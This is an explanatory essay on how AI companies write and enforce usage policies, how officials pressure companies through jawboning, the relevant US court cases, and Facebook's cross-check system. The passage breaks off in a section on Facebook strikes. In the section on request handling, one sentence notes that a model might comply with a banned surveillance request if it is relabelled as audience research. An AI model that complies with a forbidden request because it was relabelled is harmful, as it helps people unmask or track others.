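# Political pressure and the selective enforcement of AI providers' usage policies

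## How AI companies write and enforce usage policies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and similar companies sell access to AI models, general-purpose systems that write text, analyse documents and carry out tasks on a computer. Each company publishes a usage policy, often called an acceptable use policy, that sets rules for how people may use its models. The rules bind everyone who uses the service, and the company enforces them itself. Enforcement means any action it takes to uphold the rules, from refusing a request during a chat to closing an account, cancelling a contract or reporting a user to the police.

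Few of these decisions need approval from outside the company, so officials and political parties have a reason to press the company over them. A government may want permission for something the rules forbid. A party may want a rival's accounts closed or its own supporters left alone. If the company gives in and applies a rule differently to similar cases because of who the user is or which side the use serves, it is enforcing the rule selectively. How easily this can happen depends on how much discretion the rules leave and who exercises it.

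### What the rules cover

Usage policies vary a good deal between companies. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, the Stanford researcher Klyman (2024) coded every line of 30 developers' policies as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's had 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Nine startups restricted political content such as campaigning or lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Only seven of the 30 policies mentioned surveillance.

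Klyman also found that more policies named disinformation (26) than harm to children (21), and he took this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the size of the harm. The count is weak evidence for that because all 30 policies already banned illegal content. Developers could rely on that ban to cover child abuse material, whereas most disinformation is legal and needs its own rule.

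Several companies have since rewritten their policies, and the current wordings on surveillance differ widely. Among the three largest providers, Anthropic covers the subject at greatest length in its *Usage Policy*. The current version dates from 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy forbids customers to track a person without consent by monitoring location, biometrics, online activities, communications or associations, whether live or by analysing data collected earlier. It also forbids unmasking pseudonymous people in order to surveil them, and suggesting whom to investigate or arrest. It makes exceptions for fraud checks that people have agreed to, anonymised analysis, journalism, and legal research by police and courts. These exceptions apply only if the activity does not serve a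 forbidden purpose, so someone at Anthropic still has to decide what the purpose was.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", but lets the company make exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public".

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban monitoring or profiling people's "private or sensitive information" without authorisation. They also list things customers may never do, including real-time biometric identification in public spaces. Identification after the fact is not on that list, though the general ban might cover it. A separate rule bars any use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence "without our review and approval". OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025 required approval only for national security and intelligence work.

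### What happens to a request

Suppose a contractor for a city police force uploads several thousand posts about a protest and asks a chatbot to identify who runs the pseudonymous accounts. Anthropic's rules forbid this on several grounds, and Google's one-line rule probably covers it. Under OpenAI's rules, much depends on whether OpenAI has approved the police force for that use.

The trust and safety staff who write and apply a usage policy make the first decision when they choose its words. At Anthropic this is the Safeguards team, and *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the team drafts the policy and tests it with outside specialists in areas such as terrorism and child safety. A company can reword a rule whenever it likes and may explain little about the change. OpenAI's changelog describes its January 2024 revision as an effort to be clearer and more specific, but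 Klyman, relying on press reports, records that the revision removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses. When Anthropic rewrote its law-enforcement section in August 2025, it told customers in *Usage policy update* that nothing allowed or prohibited had changed. Outsiders could compare the two versions of the text but not the enforcement decisions made under them.

The contractor first encounters the policy through the model itself. Developers train models to decline requests that would break the rules, and at Anthropic the Safeguards team works with the staff who do this later stage of training, called fine-tuning. No employee reviews the contractor's request at this point. The people who chose the training examples have already determined, for all users, roughly what the model will refuse, but the training is imprecise. The model might refuse, help with half the task, or comply if the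 contractor calls it audience research.

Anthropic monitors conversations as they happen using classifiers, smaller or specially instructed versions of its own model that each look for one kind of violation. If a classifier detects a possible violation, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they broke a rule. Other tools summarise many exchanges and examine the summaries for patterns over time, since a network of fake accounts may look harmless one message at a time. Staff have discretion over the thresholds. Anthropic explains in *Safeguards warnings and appeals* that warnings to business customers depend on the level of violations across the customer's whole account, but it does not give the level.

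Human reviewers have more room for judgement. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review what its automated systems flag. They read the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, then dismiss the case, pass it up for closer review, or find a violation. The decision depends heavily on intent, which the company admits its automated systems may miss. A reviewer with the contractor's file has to guess whether this is a police investigation, an academic project or a private grudge. Investigators also actively search for serious misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI flagged accounts linked to the Chinese government that had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media conversations.

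The companies commit themselves to very little about how they will penalise violations. Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the account, when it merely suspects a violation. On the enforcement page of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google promises a notice once it has confirmed a violation, and reserves restrictions, which can cover the user's whole Google account, for repeated violations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the factors the company weighs, including severity and past violations, but gives no scale linking offences to penalties. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked reply as typical and a ban as rare.

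The most serious step is a report to the police. OpenAI notifies police on its own initiative when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it calls its criteria flexible because a user may never state a target, a weapon or a date. When a government requests a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Reporting child sexual abuse material involves much less judgement. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, and it found more than four-fifths of them by matching files against a database of known images.

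### Exceptions, appeals and published figures

A customer such as a police force may also have an exception that allows it to do what the general usage policy forbids. Anthropic runs programmes through which security and life-science researchers can apply for exceptions, and it can write separate terms for government customers if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that let selected agencies use its model for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns.

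OpenAI decides case by case, based on the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. For governments it adds fixed limits, including one on mass domestic surveillance. Its principles for national security partnerships define this as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, as well as retaliation against people for exercising their rights. A programme that a legislature has authorised and limited in some way seems to fall outside the first part of that definition. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up like case law, but it plans to share the precedents with its own staff and does not promise to publish them. Klyman pointed out in 2024 that under custom contracts, the company and its client know what is permitted but regulators and the public do not.

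A user who loses an account can appeal to the company that made the decision. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team writes the rules, runs the detection, and reviews the appeals. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its warning emails but says only that it "may" tell people why it sanctioned them, and it is hard to contest a sanction without knowing the reason.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). This sixteenfold rise doesn't reliably show how much stricter enforcement became, because the 2026 page counts breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries as well as the usage policy, while the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy.

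Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000 of them, nearly 11%. In the second half of 2024, they won about 4% of 36,000 appeals, based on figures in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). Either Anthropic now makes more mistakes or it is more willing to admit them, and the figures don't show which. Together, the successful appeals reversed fewer than four in every thousand bans. Anthropic doesn't break down the ban total by rule or give figures for refusals or warnings. EU law requires it to report in more detail on some features of its chatbot, which it does in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

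### How AI services differ from social media

Much of the experience with political pressure on online rules comes from social media, where posts are public. When a platform removes a post, readers can notice that it is missing and the author can share copies, so critics can debate the decision. Conversations with a chatbot, however, are private, so if a company sanctions a user over one, only the user and the company know.

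Platforms also mostly act after someone has posted, whereas an AI company builds much of its enforcement into the product, so the model never produces the forbidden text. A single change in training can change what the model gives millions of people. A user who is refused can report a bad answer but has no case to appeal. Refusals are easier for outsiders to test than bans, because anyone can send a model the same request twice with the parties swapped and compare the replies. Testing bans this way would require breaking the rules on purpose.

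AI companies sell their models to the governments that may pressure them. OpenAI's *Government national security partnerships* describes an agreement that includes restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reports that by September 2025, Anthropic's surveillance rule had annoyed US law enforcement agencies and the Trump administration. Officials can complain about a platform's moderation, but if they dislike an AI provider's rule, they may also be able to cancel an order.

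### How much the rules count in court

Judges have had little occasion to check how companies apply their usage policies, partly because the legal basis for enforcing them is weak. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) examines how a developer might sue a user who breaks its terms. A developer can license only what it owns, and the paper argues that copyright probably covers neither a model's outputs nor its weights, the numbers that training produces. Suing for breach of contract is also difficult, since some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free. And a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a third party who obtains a model's output owes the developer nothing.

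When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction over its terms. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion offered an obvious test case, because people used them to make sexual images of real people without consent, in breach of the licence. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than the developers, went to court over this abuse. Klyman added that enforcement is harder for companies that release their model weights for anyone to download, because they have few ways to see what users do next.

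A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce its usage policy despite the policy's weak legal footing, because it can close an account without asking a judge. But because the footing is weak, companies don't sue, so courts don't interpret the rules and the company's own reading is usually final.

### What counts as selective enforcement

The definition of selective enforcement depends on what counts as "like cases". Suppose OpenAI approves surveillance work for a police force that answers to an independent court, and refuses a force that answers to nobody. The decision depends on who the customer is, but for a reason related to risk that OpenAI could also apply to the next applicant. If it then approves the second force because a minister telephoned, it has enforced the rule selectively. A company's critics and defenders can agree on the definition and still disagree about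 almost every case, because they disagree about which differences are relevant.

Selective enforcement is easy to confuse with other kinds of unfairness. It occurs when, for example, two political consultants each ask a model to unmask anonymous critics of their candidate, and the company bans the opposition's consultant but not the governing party's.

The wording of a usage policy can itself be biased. Klyman found that the Chinese companies Baidu and DeepSeek forbid users to generate content "subverting state power" or "overthrowing the socialist system", in language drawn from Chinese regulation. Even if Baidu applied that rule consistently, it would restrict dissidents but not the government's supporters.

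Unequal results, meaning a difference in how often a company sanctions two groups, can arise even when staff apply a fair rule fairly. If 4% of accounts on one side and 1% on the other run fake personas, and the sides have equal numbers of accounts, even-handed enforcement will close four times as many accounts on the first side. Complaints of bias will then sound as convincing as they would if the staff were partisan.

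Ordinary inconsistency in enforcement doesn't favor any political side. One reviewer may read a flagged conversation as a threat and another may read it as a joke. A company that bans millions of accounts in six months will make many of these errors, and Anthropic's 42,000 reversals presumably include some. These errors make political pressure harder to detect, because a ban that someone asked for, or a violation that a manager quietly let pass, looks like another mistake to outsiders.

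## How officials apply pressure, and when it becomes unlawful

Officials who want a company to change a decision often have no legal power to order it, or would rather not use the power they have. Instead they call, write a letter, post on social media, or raise the subject at a meeting about something else. Americans use the term "jawboning" for this kind of informal pressure on a private company to do what no law requires. Much of it is lawful, but US law forbids it once it becomes coercion, meaning that it carries a stated or implied threat of punishment. Courts worked out that line over sixty years in disputes about bookshops, insurers and social media, and an AI provider under such pressure can expect judges to reason from those cases.

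### The levers

Officials apply pressure most bluntly by threatening prosecution. In June 2025 CNN interviewed the developer of ICEBlock, an iPhone app whose users reported where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said that her department was working with prosecutors to see whether they could charge CNN. Pamela Bondi, then Attorney General, said that the developer had "better watch out". The *Verified Complaint for Civil Rights Violations* (2026), which opened a lawsuit described below, includes both remarks. It also states that Donald Trump, as a candidate in 2024, threatened Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with "life in prison". Meta loosened its moderation rules after the election. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to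 the threats, he said "Probably", though this was only his guess about Zuckerberg's motive.

An agency needs less evidence to investigate a company than to prosecute it, because it can open an investigation on suspicion. Whatever the inquiry finds, the company has to pay lawyers and hand over documents, and its customers and investors grow nervous. Large companies also tend to have broken some rule, and an official who knows of a violation can offer to overlook it.

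Officials can pressure a company by threatening legislation that would take away something it depends on. Social media companies depend on Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields them from most lawsuits over what their users post. Liz Murrill, Louisiana's Republican attorney general, told O'Neil (2026), in *Consent Decree Marks Final Defeat of 'Orwellian' Biden 'Censorship Regime'*, that the Biden administration had threatened that immunity and that the threat was enough. No single official can repeal a statute, so the threat is weak from a lone senator and much stronger when one party holds Congress and the White House. AI companies are probably more exposed than social media companies, since legislatures are still writing most of the licensing and liability rules that will apply to them.

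A government can pressure a company by cancelling orders for its products. Because buyers may choose their suppliers, it is hard to tell punishment from an ordinary purchasing decision. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that a government generally may not end an existing contract to punish the contractor's speech. Anthropic's lawsuits over its dispute with the Pentagon raise a related question.

Public shaming requires no legal power. On the day of the CNN interview, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the app an incitement to violence against ICE officers. Any penalty that follows comes from customers, shareholders and angry supporters.

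Officials leave the least evidence when they apply pressure by withholding favours. Companies want merger approvals, export licences, tariff relief and permits for data centres, and an agency can delay an application without giving a reason. Nobody makes a statement that a court could examine later, and even the company may not know whether the delay is a punishment.

### Why officials rarely need to carry out a threat

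Suppose an official asks Apple to remove a free app that brings it $1,000 a year, and Apple's lawyers see a 1% chance that refusing will lead to an inquiry costing $50 million. Refusing then has an expected cost of $500,000, so Apple would save money on average by removing the app, even though its lawyers are 99% sure that the official is bluffing. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would give the same result. The app may be its developer's whole livelihood but is worth almost nothing to Apple, which explains why officials pressure Apple rather than the developer.

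Carrying out a threat is also risky for the official, because prosecutors have to prove their charges, and a company that wins in court no longer has to worry about them. A threat that nobody acts on is never tested in court and can pressure a company for years.

In Backpage v. Dart (2015), the federal appeals court in Chicago considered a letter from Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, urging Visa and Mastercard to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified-advertising site with a section for sexual services. Both companies cut Backpage off within days. Dart had no authority over either company, and he argued that he had only expressed an opinion. The court found that he had made a threat, and held that such a threat is grounds for a lawsuit "even if it turns out to be empty".

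An AI provider can give in to an official more easily than Visa did, because its dealings with users are private and there may be no public complaint to weigh against the official's displeasure.

### Where persuasion turns into coercion

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to encourage morality in youth. It sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for readers under 18. In each notice, the commission thanked the distributor in advance for its cooperation, reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecution, and mentioned that the local police had the list too. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. A police officer usually visited some days later to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped ordering the listed titles and pulled unsold copies from the shops.

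Four publishers sued. The state replied that its commission only gave advice, that it couldn't punish anybody, and that Silverstein was free to ignore it. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). It reasoned that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers, so Silverstein's compliance was not voluntary. The Court also objected that no judge had ruled on whether the listed books were obscene, that the publishers had no hearing, and that adults lost access to books they had a right to buy.

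The Court returned to the problem in NRA v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. Her agency was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association, a US gun-rights group, sold its members and that broke New York law in several ways. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida high school in February 2018, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market that underwrote some of the policies. According to the NRA, she told them that her agency would care less about Lloyd's other infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. She then sent letters urging every insurer and bank she regulated to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms cut ties with the NRA and paid fines in the millions of dollars.

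All nine justices held that the NRA had stated a valid claim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's test is whether the official's conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had been using four questions to decide this, and she treated them as useful guides with no fixed weights:

- What words and tone did the official use?
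- Did the official have power over the company?
- Did the company take the message as a threat?
- Did the official mention bad consequences for refusing?

All of them weighed against Vullo. She had direct authority over Lloyd's, Lloyd's did what she wanted, and her alleged offer to overlook infractions made the consequences depend on Lloyd's answer. Sotomayor added that inducements can coerce as well as threats can, which matters when officials withhold favours. Vullo could condemn the NRA as harshly as she liked and prosecute its illegal insurance, but she could not use her regulatory power to silence its advocacy. The NRA's victory gained it little against Vullo herself. In 2025 an appeals court held her immune from damages because the law had been too unclear in 2018.

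In Kennedy v. Warren (2023), an appeals court found that a senator's letter to Amazon was lawful persuasion. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had complained that Amazon's search results promoted a book with false claims about COVID-19, and asked the company to review its algorithms. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who wrote the book's foreword, sued. The court asked the same four questions and concluded that Warren's language was strong, but that one senator has no power to punish Amazon and nothing suggested Amazon had felt threatened. The court might well have ruled differently if the same letter had come from an official with an open investigation into Amazon.

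### Murthy v. Missouri and the consent decree

The largest jawboning case began in 2022, when the Republican attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana, later joined by five social media users, sued the Biden administration. They alleged that the White House and several agencies had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, issued a broad order against the officials in July 2023, and an appeals court narrowed it. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by six votes to three, without deciding whether the alleged pressure was unlawful.

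The Court decided the case on standing, the rule that someone who sues in federal court must show that the defendant caused the injury and that a court order would help. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion pointed out that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate, used their own judgement, and had tightened some rules before the officials contacted them. Plaintiffs therefore had to connect particular removals to particular officials, and most could not. Jill Hines, a health activist from Louisiana, came closest. She managed, barely, to link some past restrictions on her pages to the White House, but she wanted protection from future ones, and by 2024 there was little sign that the pressure would resume. Barrett also wrote that many of Doughty's findings of fact appeared "clearly erroneous".

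Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that Hines had shown enough to have standing and that the officials' conduct was coercive. He called it subtler than Vullo's and warned that future officials would learn that a campaign run with enough sophistication may go unchecked. The next section examines what the officials' contacts changed inside the platforms.

Under Barrett's reasoning, the broader a company's own rules, the easier it is to attribute a decision to the company rather than to an official. This is a problem for anyone who loses access to an AI model, because usage policies are broad enough that nearly any ban will fit a rule the company had already published.

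The Murthy case went back to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to gather more evidence. Under President Trump, the Justice Department stopped defending the officials, and in March 2026 it settled the case through a consent decree, an agreement between the parties that a judge approves and can enforce. The terms, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, are much narrower than the announcements implied.

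The decree binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but not the White House, the Justice Department or any other agency. For ten years, the three may not threaten to punish Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube for leaving protected speech up, and may not direct or veto the platforms' moderation decisions. These limits cover only the plaintiffs' own posts, on accounts they must list for the government. The decree does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, and it covers Google and Meta only through YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. An official could therefore press OpenAI or Anthropic, or press Google over its Gemini chatbot, without violating the decree.

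Enforcement of the decree is also weak. A plaintiff who suspects a breach must notify the agency and give it at least fifteen business days to fix it. After that, the judge may order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and may declare it void, but may impose no other penalty. The agencies can still give platforms information and tell them that a post is wrong, as long as they make no threat.

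Accounts differ on what the settlement proves. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office, in *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, presents it as the end of a censorship campaign and credits the lawsuit with uncovering 20,000 pages of documents. The Justice Department (2026) announced that the Biden administration had "coerced social media companies". DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, replies that no court ever found this and that the decree contains an express denial of any admission. She argues that the government wanted to lose and that the agencies kept the right to do roughly what they had done before. DiResta has a stake in this dispute because she worked at the Stanford research centre that the plaintiffs accused of helping the government, but the text of the decree supports her on the absence of findings.

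Some people on the plaintiffs' side were also unimpressed. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reports that the Brownstone Institute, which opposed COVID-19 restrictions, called the government's concessions "decorative". But the *Washington Post*'s editorial board praised the agreement as an example that future litigants can cite against the government, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

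DiResta describes a second settlement, between the State Department and the conservative outlets The Daily Wire and The Federalist, that goes further. It bars the department until 2036 from funding, promoting or using tools meant to suppress or downgrade Americans' protected speech. This would presumably include AI systems built for that purpose. The settlement binds only the State Department, so it does not protect AI companies from anyone else.

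### Rosado v. Bondi

Three weeks after the Justice Department announced the Murthy settlement, a court found that Attorney General Bondi had probably coerced Facebook and Apple into suppressing speech. The department had just accused the Biden administration of doing the same to social media companies.

Kassandra Rosado started a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" in January 2025. By October, nearly 100,000 people had joined to share where they had seen ICE agents. Facebook's moderators had removed five posts and told Rosado that those violations "don't hurt your group". Mark Hodges's company, Kreisau Group, made Eyes Up, an app that stores users' videos of ICE operations. Moderators checked each video before publishing it, so the app was of little use for tracking agents in real time. Apple reviewed Eyes Up in August 2025, asked for some unrelated fixes and approved it.

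Apple removed ICEBlock on 2 October, and Bondi told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding" the removal. Apple removed Eyes Up on 3 October and told Hodges that information from law enforcement showed the app broke its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". According to the complaint, Apple had removed only three apps by US developers under that rule in 2022, four in 2023 and none in 2024.

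Facebook came under pressure ten days later. Laura Loomer, an activist with influence in the administration, tagged Bondi and Noem in a post about the Chicago group and complained that Zuckerberg had "faced zero punishment". Within two days Facebook had disabled the group, saying it had broken the site's standards "multiple times". Facebook's published policy is to remove a group when its moderators create or approve forbidden posts, and the moderators of Rosado's group had done neither. Bondi announced that Facebook had acted after "outreach" from her department. Noem thanked the department and promised to prosecute people who exposed agents' identities "to the fullest extent of the law".

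Rosado and Kreisau Group sued in February 2026 with lawyers from FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation. The government relied on standing, as the Biden administration had. Judge Jorge Alonso ruled against it on 17 April, because three facts filled the gap that had sunk the Murthy plaintiffs:

1. Facebook and Apple had already looked at the group and the app and found them acceptable.
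2. Both reversed themselves immediately after the officials contacted them.
3. The officials publicly took credit.

Any one of these alone would have left room for doubt, because a company may change its mind after a second look and politicians claim credit for decisions they did not cause. Together, they left very little to be explained by the companies' own judgement.

Alonso observed that Bondi and Noem had demanded the removals rather than asked for them. Neither had said outright that she would prosecute Apple or Facebook, but both had accompanied their demands with talk of arrests and prosecution, and he found that these hints were enough to count as coercion under Bantam Books. The administration defended the demands on safety grounds, with the Department of Homeland Security maintaining that apps of this kind are illegal and put officers in danger. Officers' safety is a serious interest,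 and nothing in the ruling stops an official from warning a platform about a specific post that threatens an agent. But it was harder to justify removing an archive of old videos on that ground.

The two sides could not agree on the wording of an order, so Alonso followed the one from Backpage v. Dart, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Rosado v. Bondi*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) forbids the officials and their staff to use demands, pressure or threats to keep the group or the app down. It also required the government to email the ruling to the people it had contacted at Meta and Apple. In November 2026, after Bondi and Noem had left office, the government agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*.

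The order does not restore the group or the app. Facebook and Apple were not defendants, and they had not violated the Constitution. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, adds in his blog post *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* that restoring them is the companies' editorial choice, so a judge cannot compel it. He concludes that the government had in effect already won by sidelining both tools for months. Apple had rejected Hodges's appeal before the suit. Four days after the settlement, the Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) still listed only the app's website and Google's store as places to get it. Rosado had opened a second group on the day she lost the first. It has about half as many members, and she now vets everyone who joins and allows only posts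 about sightings.

### What the law leaves open

The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a user whom Facebook or OpenAI bans for political reasons, even at an official's request, has no free-speech claim against the company unless the government was so involved that the company's act counts as the state's own. Goldman lists more than twenty earlier decisions in such disputes, most of them defeats for users who said that officials were behind a platform's decision. In one, O'Handley v. Weber (2023), a California election office reported a lawyer's tweet through a portal that Twitter had set up for such reports, and Twitter later suspended him. The appeals court found no coercion because Twitter had been free to ignore the report.

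The Supreme Court went further in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) and recognized that the companies have free-speech rights of their own. Florida and Texas had limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, because lawmakers there believed the platforms were suppressing conservatives. The Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but a majority explained that selecting and arranging other people's posts is expression, and that a state may not interfere with it merely to correct the balance of opinion. The reasoning that protects companies from officials who would dictate their moderation also protects a company's decision to please those officials.

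Courts have not settled how far Moody applies to AI. In a separate opinion, Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform hands moderation to an AI tool and tells it to remove "hateful" content. AI providers enforce much of their usage policies this way, through training and classifiers. If courts deny First Amendment protection to automated decisions, legislators will have more room to dictate what AI systems refuse.

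Companies may also comply voluntarily. An executive may agree with the official, want to be helpful, or fear a consequence that nobody has mentioned. The law covers only threats that a reasonable listener would recognise. Goldman asks what would have happened if Bondi and Noem had simply posted a thank-you to Facebook and Apple for helping ICE. The removals would have been the same, but the plaintiffs would have had far less evidence to present in court. He suspects that the two officials were boasting only to impress the president.

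An AI user would struggle to establish Alonso's three facts. Providers rarely review and approve an ordinary account before banning it, so there is usually no earlier decision to compare. The user doesn't know when an official called the provider. The third fact is a boast by the official, and a careful official won't make one. Customers with a written exception to the usage policy are better placed, because the provider has already reviewed and accepted their use. If the provider withdrew the exception the day after a minister complained, the sequence would look much like Apple's.

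### Legitimate contact and the charge of hypocrisy

Officials have good reasons to talk to companies about what happens on their services. Police may learn that a fraud ring is using a chatbot to write its letters, and intelligence agencies may recognise a foreign network that the company cannot see. When the justices heard Murthy, Elena Kagan and Brett Kavanaugh, who had both worked in the White House, remarked that government staff routinely scold journalists over stories and ask them to hold things back. A rule that made every such call suspect would leave companies with less information for enforcing their policies and stop officials from answering falsehoods about, say, a vaccine. The consent decree and the Vullo opinion both protect this kind of contact. But a useful tip and a veiled order can use the same words, and whether the words amount to an order depends on how the listener sees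 the speaker's power.

Each party tends to object to this pressure only when the other applies it. In the March 2026 announcement, Bondi promised that the Justice Department would "never waver on protecting Americans' right to speak freely", while the suit over her own demands to Apple and Facebook was already before a judge. In a separate case brought by ICEBlock's developer, her department later argued that Apple may have acted on its own incentives, the same reasoning that had defeated Republicans in Murthy. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also discusses this inconsistency. Goldman accuses the president's supporters of excusing worse conduct than they had condemned, though his contempt for Doughty and the officials makes him unlikely to be impartial.

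Republicans can fairly reply that Murthy did not clear Biden's officials. The justices never decided whether those officials had coerced the platforms, and three of them thought they had. Many Democrats also treated the complaint as a conspiracy theory, then found jawboning alarming in 2025. But the two cases came out differently because of the evidence, not the parties involved. The Rosado plaintiffs had an earlier approval, a sudden reversal and a confession, while the Murthy plaintiffs mostly had a general climate of pressure. Some organisations have held to one standard. The American Civil Liberties Union represented the NRA before the Supreme Court despite disagreeing with it on gun policy.

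### A contrast from India

In India, the threat of liability is written into the law. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects online services from liability for what their users post, but a service loses that protection if a government agency notifies it of unlawful content and it fails to remove the content promptly. In 2024 the Home Ministry opened Sahyog, a portal through which central agencies and state police forces can send such notices. X sued, calling Sahyog a censorship portal and arguing that the government should have to use a separate blocking procedure, which requires written reasons and a review committee.

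The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's case in September 2025, and the judge declined to import American free-speech doctrine into the Indian constitution. In the United States, a police notice that puts a platform's legal immunity at stake would immediately raise a Bantam Books question, but the Indian court treated it as ordinary regulation. Indian notices do leave a written record, which Rosado would have lacked if Bondi had not spoken publicly. A month after the ruling, the government limited the power to send notices to senior officers and required them to give reasons. The same request to an AI company can therefore be an unlawful threat in the United States and a binding notice in India.

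## What partisan pressure did inside social media companies

The judges in Murthy and Rosado had to infer a platform's motives from the outside. Since 2020, leaks, subpoenas and the sale of Twitter have exposed thousands of messages that employees wrote while deciding what to do. Most come from Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, and they cover pressure from Republicans, Democrats and India's governing party. Officials mostly dealt with government-affairs staff, whom Facebook calls its public policy team, rather than with trust and safety staff. At Facebook, though, the people who wrote the content rules reported to the head of public policy, Joel Kaplan, a former official in George W. Bush's administration.

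### Cross-check and the prominent accounts

For most users, Facebook's software removes a post as soon as it identifies a likely violation. For users on its cross-check lists, Facebook left posts up until employees had taken a second look. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) says the company built the system to prevent over-enforcement, which is a reasonable aim. Meta told the Oversight Board (2022), a body it funds to review its moderation decisions, that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even 99% accuracy would leave a million daily mistakes, and a mistake involving a head of government can harm the company far more than one involving an ordinary user.

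In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed how far Facebook's cross-check lists had grown, using documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* recounts that the lists covered millions of accounts and that posts Facebook would otherwise have removed drew billions of views. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* (2022) quotes a confidential internal review from 2019 that described the favouritism as "not publicly defensible".

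The Board found that listed users benefited in two ways. Their posts stayed up during a review that averaged more than five days, the period when a post draws most of its views. Reviewers also applied Meta's full set of rules to their posts, including exceptions that depend on context, while an ordinary user's post seldom reached anyone with the authority to apply those exceptions. Platformer, citing the full opinion, reports that reviews in the United States averaged about 12 days, that one decision took 222 days, and that the United States and Canada supplied 42% of the posts reviewed under the lists but only 9% of daily users. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones.

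No politician had to ask for this protection. Meta had clear criteria for listing government leaders and much vaguer ones for journalists and activists. An official's Facebook post attacking a journalist could therefore get the slow review while the journalist's reply got the fast one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the lists also favoured one party, because Meta withheld the full data on who was listed.

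The Board accepted that some posts deserve a second review, but it wanted the team responsible for those reviews to stop reporting to public policy staff. Meta agreed only in part. It replied that reviewers consult public policy as one of many teams, and that all its teams ultimately answer to "the same leadership".

### The strikes that Facebook removed in 2020

Cross-check delayed penalties. In the summer of 2020, Facebook employees found that colleagues had been erasing them.

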